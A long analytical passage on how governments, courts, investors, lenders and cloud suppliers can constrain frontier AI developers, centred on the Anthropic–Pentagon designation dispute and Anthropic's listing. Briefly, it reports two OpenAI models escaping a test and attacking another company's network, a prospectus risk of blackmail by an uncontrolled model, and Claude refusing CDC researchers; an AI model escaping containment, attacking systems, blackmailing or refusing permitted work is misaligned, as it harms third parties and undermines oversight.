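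Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. OpenAI could not normally sue over a violation of someone else's constitutional rights, but it could argue that the same conduct breached its contract, which it says it has the right to terminate. But termination would come after the violation and would withdraw the whole service, including the many uses that nobody objects to.

Technical safeguards can act before harm occurs. OpenAI says it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud and keeps full discretion over its "safety stack". This includes classifiers, which are programs that check requests and responses for forbidden uses. A classifier could block an attempt to match a million faces against driving-licence photographs before the model returned any names. OpenAI also says that its security-cleared staff will be involved and that it can independently verify whether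 the Pentagon respects its limits. Anthropic had no comparable view of how Claude Gov was used. If OpenAI's claims are accurate, it kept more practical control than Anthropic had, even though it accepted weaker contract wording than Anthropic wanted.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, though OpenAI was a rival that had just replaced his company. The safeguards do have limits. A classifier cannot easily tell whether an analyst has a warrant, or what officials will do with an innocuous-looking answer. OpenAI has not disclosed which contract term prevails if its software blocks a lawful request, and Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would want the block removed. Altman told employees that he hoped good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The safeguards therefore depend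 as much on OpenAI's bargaining position as on its contract.

### How much each side could lose

The agreement's $200 million ceiling, spread over two years, comes to $100 million a year. That is at most about 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. The company could easily have given up that money to keep its restrictions.

Exclusion put much more revenue at risk than the agreement itself. Anthropic told the California court that if the government's measures stood in full, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's yearly ceiling. Anthropic made these forecasts as a litigant, so it had an incentive to make them large.

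There is less evidence of losses that had already happened. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin wrote in her order that more than 100 business customers had made inquiries expressing fear and doubt. This is a weaker claim than the one Anthropic's lawyer made in March about customers wanting to pause or cancel. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring. Lin gave this little weight because her preliminary injunction had blocked the measures since late March, so the growth could not show what would have happened without the injunction.

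In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard Anthropic's other case, also accepted that the company would probably suffer some harm that no later award could repair. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* reports that the judges credited evidence of cancelled federal contracts and departing customers. They still refused to suspend the designation. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war.

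The Pentagon also stood to lose, because its commanders reportedly depended on Anthropic's model and it needed months to replace it. OpenAI's agreement reduced that dependence but didn't end the government's interest in Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with advanced cyber capabilities, and press reports indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

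Anthropic kept the two bans despite all of this. The simple compliance test covers only what Anthropic lost by refusing, but the company also believed that giving in would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Refusing also brought some commercial benefit, since the boycott of ChatGPT helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. A developer that cared less about these uses, or had less money, would probably have signed.

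### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had issued designations under two statutes, one of which requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. The California case covered the other designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, 2 to 1 for the government |
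| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national-security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Whose actions can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Procedural failures | Serious | Harmless |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Free-speech and due-process claims | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

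The statute in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this covers secret attacks, not a supplier's open refusal to change its stated terms. She noted that the government had abandoned its original claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The government still feared that the company might secretly corrupt a future model, but she found no articulable basis for that fear.

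She also found that officials had skipped steps the law requires. Congress requires them to explain which milder measures they considered, and they never did. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

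Lin relied heavily on the government's own words in her free speech analysis. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The company's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and the government threatened a designation only after the argument became public. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. In her view, it had also violated due process by acting without giving Anthropic a chance to respond.

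The D.C. Circuit considered a broader definition in Section 4713, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. He and Rao accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

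The majority asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two incidents that persuaded it. Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had allegedly objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had found both incidents unconvincing. The researchers were using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed before the ban that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

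Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read section 4713 as requiring the same malicious intent as the other statute, which would have made this designation unlawful too. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". Her reading has some support in the text, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malice, and judges often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. Katsas replied that "manipulate" doesn't always imply a bad motive.

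The rulings differ mainly over why the Pentagon acted. They conflict less on the statutes than the results suggest, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. Katsas and Rao thought Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a term he considered essential, which a buyer may do. Their account explains the timing of the break, since Amodei had criticised military uses of AI before without losing any business. Lin's account better explains the breadth of the reaction, since a department that only wanted different terms could have moved to OpenAI without telling every military contractor to abandon Anthropic. The appeals court did not have to explain those wider orders because it was reviewing only the formal designation.

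Both decisions are in effect for now. Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the department. According to a law-firm alert published by Mondaq, a contractor may still be able to use Claude for unrelated commercial or office work but should be ready to document the separation. By mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe.

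On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who backed the request. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. The court had not ruled by then.

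### A buyer can loosen restrictions too

The Pentagon got much of what it wanted before it punished any company. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its military restrictions in the negotiations over GenAI.mil, and OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard within days of starting talks. The designation gained the Pentagon little more, since Anthropic still refused to drop its last two restrictions.

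Competition makes it easier for a large buyer to remove a restriction than for a supplier to keep one. If four developers can do the work and three refuse to allow autonomous weapons, the Pentagon needs only the fourth. A buyer that wants stricter safeguards also needs only one willing supplier, but the others can keep selling products with weaker safeguards to everyone else.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 gives the Pentagon a further advantage. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, whether a refusal is acceptable or a supply-chain risk depends largely on whether the department needs the blocked function. A developer bidding for defence work might therefore leave out a safeguard it would otherwise include. Tillipman warned in March that companies afraid of a designation would accept the government's terms, and the September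 ruling gives them more reason to be afraid.

The same statute could also support demands for more caution. "Any person" includes a foreign hacker, so the Pentagon could probably exclude a model whose developer protects it badly from tampering. It could also require outside security testing for a model to stay eligible, with the same threat to a developer's wider business that Anthropic faced. Hegseth chose to seek fewer restrictions, and neither the law nor the size of the contract pushed the department towards that aim. A later defence secretary could use the same powers to seek more restrictions.

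So far, use restrictions seem to have loosened only for what the military buys. Anthropic wrote a more permissive policy for Claude Gov and kept stricter terms for its commercial customers, and no evidence emerged from the dispute that either company weakened the model it sells to the public. But most of the people the two bans would have protected are not customers. An American whose records end up in a military database has no contract with the Pentagon or the developer, and had no right to be consulted when OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on the word "intentionally".

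## What investors and lenders can require, and what they have required

Before they invest, investors can ask for a say in how a developer behaves, which most people affected by AI cannot do. Investors have put pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of that pressure is on the public record. They mostly sought a share of the profits, a company structure that would let them own a stake, or the return of a chief executive. The clearest safety terms came from two state attorneys general.

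### What each instrument could do

| Instrument | When investors can use it | An AI safety version | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat or veto | When they negotiate a private funding round | The developer needs their consent to weaken its safety policy | Board minutes, and the old and new policies |
| Information right | From signing, usually while they hold a minimum stake | The developer sends them every outside evaluation in full | Whether their copy matches the evaluator's |
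| Staged payment | Before each instalment | The next instalment falls due after an independent security audit | The auditor's report |
| Loan covenant | While the loan is outstanding | The developer won't release a model that fails an agreed test | Release dates against test reports |
| Listing disclosure | At the listing and in regular reports afterwards | The developer describes serious incidents and postponed releases | The filings, against what later emerges |
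| Shareholder proposal | At the annual meeting, once a shareholder qualifies | The board reports on who can halt a release | The vote, and any report that follows |
| Private engagement | At any time | Directors answer the same question in a meeting | Very little, unless one side publishes the answer |

A veto right lists decisions that the company cannot take without the investor's consent, such as selling itself or issuing shares that rank ahead of the investor's. The parties could add safety decisions to the list. An investor with such a veto could have blocked Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026. But a veto only covers decisions that the company has to bring to the investor, so a developer would not trigger it by keeping its policy and interpreting it loosely.

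A board seat lets an investor's nominee see what the other directors see, but the nominee may not understand it. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that outside directors chosen for their commitment to safety may be worse than the founders at judging risks, because they know less about the product. A banker or fund manager on the board would often have the same problem.

Information rights become awkward for investors once a company lists its shares, because securities law restricts trading on important facts that the public doesn't have. A fund that received a confidential report of a dangerous failure might have to stop trading the shares until the failure became public, so many funds would rather not receive such reports. A trading restriction matters less to a bank that plans to hold its loan until repayment, which probably makes the bank a better recipient for detailed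 test results.

Staged payments are already common in frontier AI. Google's next $20 billion for Anthropic depends on performance targets, and part of Amazon's commitment depends on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page the share-trading company Augment published before the filing was public. Investors could therefore add a safety milestone without any new legal mechanism. Press coverage of these deals mentions performance targets but not safety tests. This is weak evidence that the deals don't require safety tests, because investment agreements and side letters are often confidential and reporters tend to look for the price.

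### A covenant tied to an outside test

Suppose a group of banks lends a developer $15 billion, the size of Anthropic's credit line. A safety covenant in plain words might read:

> 1. Before the developer lets anyone outside its training team use a new frontier model, the agreed evaluator will test the version the developer intends to use.
> 2. The evaluator will measure how often the model breaks into a well-defended company network without human help. It will send its full report to the banks and the developer on the same day.
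> 3. If the model succeeds in more than one attempt in 20, the developer will not let anyone outside its training team use it until the developer has added safeguards and the evaluator has repeated the test with a lower result.
> 4. If the developer breaks this promise, the banks may stop lending at once, and the interest rate will rise by two percentage points. After 30 days the banks may demand repayment.

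The first clause covers use by the developer's own staff as well as public release, because a model can cause harm from inside the company. The third clause sets a number in advance, so the banks don't have to argue about whether a result is worrying. The figure of one in 20 is invented, and nobody knows what success rate would be safe.

A developer could get around this covenant without openly breaking it. It could call a new model an update to an old one, or submit a version with strict filters and loosen them a week after the test. It could obtain a low success rate by giving the evaluator three days and few tools, when a criminal group would have months. If the developer can replace the evaluator, it can look for a more lenient one, and if the covenant binds only the borrower, a sister company can release the model. The banks could close most of these gaps by defining a new model broadly,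 requiring a fresh test after significant changes, fixing the evaluator's minimum time and access, controlling the choice of evaluator and binding the whole corporate group. However, each added term gives the developer another reason to borrow elsewhere.

The penalties may also be too small. Two percentage points of extra interest on $15 billion come to $300 million a year, or $25 million a month. Anthropic took in that monthly amount about every three hours in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Demanding repayment would be a heavier penalty for most borrowers, but Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before its listing, so it could repay the whole loan and release the model the next day.

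The banks might also waive the covenant. In a loan shared among many banks, those holding more than half of the debt can usually waive a breach. If ten banks had lent equal amounts, six could let a launch go ahead, perhaps in return for a fee. A fee of 0.1% would cost the developer $15 million.

Banks are often reluctant to upset a borrower because they have other business with it. Morgan Stanley leads the group behind Anthropic's credit line, and Financial Express reports that the bank also led the company's share sale with Goldman Sachs. An acquiring bank in the payment-card system has a similar conflict, because it polices a retailer and earns fees from it. Loan agreements usually require every lender to consent before the borrower can pay less interest or repay less of the debt. The banks could also require every lender's consent to weaken or waive a safety covenant, or agree that no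 waiver takes effect until they have published it.

Lenders have a better reason than shareholders to ask for caution. If a risky model succeeds, the shareholders keep the gain and the lender receives only its interest, but both can lose everything if the company fails. Lenders already see some risk in Anthropic. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt seemed to be trading at a yield of around 8.5%. He adds that the shares and the bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Bond prices can reflect the chance that a lawsuit bankrupts the company, but not the chance of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that it will happen.

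### How investors used their power at OpenAI

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Five days later he had his job back, and two of the directors who had dismissed him had resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity.

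Microsoft had no formal power to reinstate Sam Altman, but nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Weiss calls this kind of influence informal control, and argues that whoever provides a start-up's capital, computing power or knowledge can overpower directors who hold all the formal rights. The episode doesn't show how much the investors could have done alone, because their threat depended on employees being willing to move.

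Investors therefore had considerable leverage, and they used it to reverse a decision the board had reportedly made partly because of safety concerns. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who argue that the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Altman stayed, the directors most worried about safety left, and prominent safety researchers later left too.

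Fried and Reiter call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and seven US states sold holdings worth nearly $1 billion in total. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

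Fried and Reiter conclude that without some check from investors, guardians of a mission will provoke a reaction that destroys it. This is plausible, but they found only three companies that have ever had such guardians, including Anthropic. They may also overstate the damage at Unilever. Its market value fell by $20 billion or more over several months, but a company that size can lose value for many other reasons.

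The clearest public example of an investor setting a condition precedent for a frontier developer came in 2025. SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI and said that the total could fall to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. SoftBank's deadline probably made delay more expensive, but OpenAI had already announced the plan in late 2024, according to Weiss.

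OpenAI's original plan would have moved control from its nonprofit to its for-profit business. In April 2025 a group that included AI researchers and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. These officials supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy them before it could restructure its nonprofit.

They obtained several safety conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director of the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions, including a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

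Fried doubts the new arrangement constrains much. He says Altman chose the current board and nearly every foundation director also sits on the board of the business, so the people holding the veto are mostly the people it is meant to restrain. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure lowered its share price in a public listing. In June 2026 OpenAI was already moving ahead with plans to go public, according to Fortune (2026).

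Still, the attorneys general got terms that SoftBank's announced condition did not include. SoftBank could have made its investment conditional on a safety committee with a veto as well as on the new structure. The two states also had an advantage over any investor, because OpenAI could find another source of capital but could not choose a different attorney general.

### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

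Anthropic gave its largest outside investors almost no votes. After the November 2026 listing, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic's shares and Google 13.7%, stakes worth about $306 billion together at the offer price of $83. Both hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary vote. The $26 billion private sale worked the same way. Its buyers were the six chip and cloud companies named earlier and the memory-chip maker Micron, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

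Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out five classes of shares from the amended prospectus:

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
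| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The limit applies to Amazon and Google as holders of Class N shares. It generally ends if they sell to an unrelated buyer, because the shares then become Class A shares. The limit restricts what the two companies can do as shareholders, but they can still apply pressure through future investment instalments, the supply of computing power and the resale of Claude.

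The co-founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many Class A shares the company issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven decides, so four people can outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect Anthropic's mission from both investors and founders. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the outside lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would at first elect one of the company's five directors and eventually three. The trustees receive advance notice of certain major decisions and can request information and resources from the company, though Anthropic can withhold some things,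 such as confidential customer information. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company.

The trust could do more through its directors than most investors could. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, or replace any who refused. It could bring about a delayed release or a stricter safety policy in the same way.

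The trust's original 2023 design let a supermajority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time. Morley and his co-authors described this as a failsafe for shareholders. Fried thinks it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. But *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay that predates the listing, argued from the same clause that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

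The new share structure seems to have changed who holds this power. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, outside investors probably can no longer remove the trustees on their own, and the trust's independence depends mostly on the people it is supposed to supervise. The founders and employees may be more loyal to the mission than a hedge fund would be, but they also own a great deal of Anthropic stock, and the trust would matter most when they disagreed with it.

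Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in mid-2026 that the trust had three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign-policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, an economist. He thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the risk of losing control of AI less well. The prospectus says the trust should have five members and lists AI safety among the fields they should know.

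Kingston also found the trust's control of the board hard to confirm from outside. In April Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors were in the majority. A director resigned in May, and Kingston then counted three trust appointees and three directors elected by shareholders. The prospectus confirms that the trust has formal control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Having the committee is better than having none, but neither man's background is in AI safety, so they will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators tell them.

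Investors may not gain much control when the founders leave. Once most founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Shareholders who wanted to change the company's direction would then have to win elections over several years, and the trust would still choose most directors.

### What the prospectus tells investors

When a company lists its shares, the public gets information that only private investors had before. If the company misleads buyers in its prospectus, they can sue it and the Securities and Exchange Commission can take action against it, so statements in a prospectus carry more legal risk than those in a blog post about safety.

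Anthropic warns in its filing that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its short-, medium- or long-term financial interests and lower the value of its shares. The company also says it may delay or abandon opportunities in order to pursue its public purpose. The risks it lists include uncertainty over how to stop its models from causing harm, sophisticated cyberattacks, and blackmail by an uncontrolled model.

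Anthropic's warnings to investors give it some room to be cautious. Someone who bought shares after reading them would struggle to argue later that the company had hidden its willingness to postpone a profitable model. But the warnings don't require Anthropic to reduce the risk, and they protect it just as well if it releases a model that causes harm, since it told investors this might happen.

The prospectus is also a sales document. Thezvi found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. According to him, it commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators but leaves the rest of Amodei's proposal for pacing AI to the industry as a whole. It also describes using AI to speed up AI development as central to the business, and suggests that the company would lose to its rivals if it didn't. An investor could reasonably conclude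 that Anthropic will accept some delays for safety but doesn't intend to fall behind.

In a safety version of these disclosures, Anthropic could report how many releases it had postponed after a failed test, how long each delay lasted and whether an outside evaluator agreed that the fault was fixed. Investors could compare those details from year to year and check them against later accounts from evaluators or former staff, which they can't do with general warnings about harm.

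### Shareholder votes and private pressure

Shareholders of a listed company in the United States can ask for a vote on a proposal at the annual meeting. Most proposals are requests that the board can ignore even if they pass. Under the SEC's long-standing rule, a shareholder must have held shares for at least a year to submit one, so people who first bought Anthropic shares in its November 2026 listing could not submit a proposal until late 2027.

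Investors would have little chance of winning a shareholder vote that the founders opposed. If 80% of Anthropic's Class A votes supported a proposal for a safety report and the founders opposed it, the proposal would receive only 39.9% of the total vote. Founders also have special voting rights at Google and Meta. *When Everyone Wants In*, a review of AI financing by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the structures those founders secured early on are still in place.

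Ordinary shareholders have more say at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder holds shares with extra votes. They could ask these companies to attach safety terms to the capital and computing power they provide to developers, which might achieve more than asking a developer controlled by its founders. A proposal can also matter without a majority, because a board has reason to avoid alienating a large minority of shareholders. At Apple's meeting in February 2024, about 37% of votes supported a union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI, though the proposal concerned disclosure and ethics, not catastrophic risks from frontier models.

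Shareholders can identify an expensive risk early without forcing the company to change. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. Legal action, rather than shareholder pressure, led to the payment.

Large funds usually prefer to talk to companies privately. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, told companies in 2023 that it expects boards to take responsibility for AI, be open about how they use it and manage the risks well. These expectations are sensible, but most frontier developers could already claim to meet them.

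Rosenbacke and colleagues propose stricter questions that an investment fund could ask a laboratory: who inside can stop a release, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They would accept an answer only if it included a named person, a date, a number, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A fund could request all of this in one letter and publish the answers for other investors to use.

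### Whether investors want caution

The argument that investors will favor caution rests on diversified funds, which own shares in almost every large company and so bear some of the damage that a dangerous model does to other businesses. As an invented example, suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company. Delaying a model to fix a fault would cost the developer $4 billion and its customers and suppliers $6 billion. The fault has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs listed companies $2 trillion, so fixing it saves them an expected $20 billion. The expected net gain is $10 billion, of which the fund's share is $100 million. The fund should therefore want the delay, even though someone who owned only the developer might not.

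The answer changes if customers and suppliers would lose $20 billion from the delay instead of $6 billion. The total cost would then be $24 billion, and the fund would prefer the launch. The fund counts these losses because diversified funds also own the chip makers, cloud companies and customers that profit from faster AI. They count more of the harm, and more of the benefits of speed, than a specialist investor does. They don't count deaths, lost freedoms or damage to people who own no shares, except where these reduce company profits.

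A fund's manager also has much weaker incentives than the fund's savers. If the manager charges 0.05% of assets a year, a $100 million gain adds $50,000 to its annual fees, which would not pay for one experienced AI specialist. Index funds generally have to buy a company's shares once it joins the index, so they can't make their investment conditional on the company accepting their terms.

Evidence from recent deals mostly suggests that investors compete for scarce shares and accept weak terms. Goodwin reports that founders in the most sought-after AI companies now ask for control of the board, ten votes for each of their shares and vetoes of their own. Investors may have to accept narrower protections, such as a veto over a sale only if it would return less than a fixed multiple of their investment. Frontier developers raise money in this part of the market, though the firm stresses that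 it is small and that investors elsewhere still get standard terms.

Investors who compete this hard for a share seem unlikely to insist on a safety covenant. They can also benefit from the developer's growth without sharing in its profits. Weiss argues that technology companies often invest to get early access to a product or to secure a market for their own goods. He therefore doubts that OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns could make them much less interested in speed. Several buyers in Anthropic's private share sale make chips or run data centres, and faster growth at Anthropic would bring them more orders.

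Rosenbacke and colleagues claim that investors won't let AI companies slow down, because they have already committed money on the assumption of speed. This is more a prediction than a finding, since they don't measure what investors do when a developer delays a model. Anthropic's listing is at least a partial test. The prospectus warned buyers that safety might cost them money, and the offering gave them no control. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that the offering was still oversubscribed and priced above its original range of $70 to $78.

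Buyers may have accepted the possibility of delay in exchange for a share of the profits, or they may not have believed that Anthropic would delay anything important. If the first explanation is right, developers can be more careful than they think they can be without losing investors. A costly delay after the listing would help show which is right, especially if the share price barely moved.

For now, Anthropic has little need to accept conditions from investors or lenders. It expected about $104.8 billion after fees from the listing and the private sale, which with its earlier cash comes to roughly $237 billion. Its purchase commitments and leases are nearly four times as large, but less than a tenth of the total is due in the year to September 2027, so it could probably meet them for a while without raising more. If revenue then grows more slowly than the bills, it will have to return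 to investors and lenders, who would be in a much stronger position to ask for a covenant than they were in November 2026.

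## What cloud and chip suppliers can require

Anthropic can manage without new investors for a while, but it could not train or run a model for a day without computing power. The company told investors that demand for advanced AI will probably exceed supply, with compute as the main limit, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. An investor who has already paid for its shares has little left to withhold, but a cloud company can still cut off its service.

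Compute is also easier to control than a developer's other inputs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that large data centres are hard to hide, their owners can deny customers access, chips can be counted, and very few companies make the best ones. Data and code, by contrast, are very easy to copy.

### What a supplier can see

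A cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and when. That is enough to estimate the size of a training run. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the job uses 40% of that capacity:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk. The supplier in this example could therefore tell from its own records that the customer was probably training a model that both laws cover. It can often also distinguish training from public use, because training keeps the chips busy for weeks, while public use rises and falls with the time of day.

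But the supplier can't tell what the model is for. A model that helps design drugs could produce the same bill as one that helps design pathogens. The supplier doesn't normally see the training data, the finished model or its test results unless the customer shares them. A chipmaker that sells its chips outright usually sees even less, and may know nothing about how they are used after delivery.

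A developer can also divide its work among suppliers. If the customer in the example split its run equally among four, each would see about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, below California's threshold. Training one model across several companies' data centres is technically awkward, but different stages can run in different places. Anthropic already rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

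### Four jobs for a cloud company

Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe four roles that cloud companies could play in overseeing AI.

| Role | What the cloud company would do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from theft | Control over its buildings, staff and networks |
| Keeping records | Record who rents large amounts of compute and how much they use | Identity checks and billing data |
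| Verifying | Check a customer's claims, such as the size of a training run | Technical evidence, often with the customer's help |
| Enforcing | Limit or end service when a customer breaks the rules | A clear rule, proof of a breach and a right to suspend |

The paper proposes that cloud companies help governments apply public rules, much as banks check their customers' identities under anti-money-laundering law. It gives little support to the idea that cloud companies should write the rules themselves.

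Governments have adopted only a small part of this. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting duty was based on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

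In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify and keep records on customers who rented enough capacity to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. The governor vetoed it, and the narrower law California passed in 2025 places no such duties on cloud companies.

Export controls come closest to giving suppliers a duty to enforce. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that companies may need a licence to provide advanced chips, or access to them, if they know someone will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency or a weapons of mass destruction programme. The rule depends on the model's purpose, which is hard for a cloud company to discover.

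Cloud companies already provide much of the security, because customers won't store valuable models in a data centre they consider unsafe. They have less commercial reason to verify compliance or enforce rules, since doing either can upset customers.

### What the standard terms forbid

Microsoft and Amazon publish acceptable use policies for their cloud services. Microsoft's standard terms, as published in 2025, prohibit illegal use, unauthorised access to other systems and the spread of malware. They also restrict use where a failure of the service could cause death or serious injury. That clause would apply to a hospital whose equipment stops during an outage, but wouldn't obviously apply to a model that works as intended and helps someone make a weapon.

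Microsoft's terms require customers to get written approval before mining cryptocurrency, which shows that the company can restrict a lawful but heavy use of its computers. The terms contain no similar requirement for training a frontier model.

Amazon's policy bans illegal activity, attacks on computer systems, and the promotion of violence, terrorism or "other serious harm". A terrorist group that trained a model to plan attacks would clearly break this policy, but a lawful developer whose model turned out to be good at planning attacks probably would not. Amazon's responsible AI policy also bars using its AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human control. But that policy covers the AI services Amazon offers, so a developer that only rents chips to build its own model seems to fall outside it.

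The general policies could still apply to what a model does. If a model escaped from a test and attacked another company's network, as two of OpenAI's models did in July, its developer might have breached either policy. The supplier could suspend service, but only after the attack. Neither policy requires a safety test before training or release.

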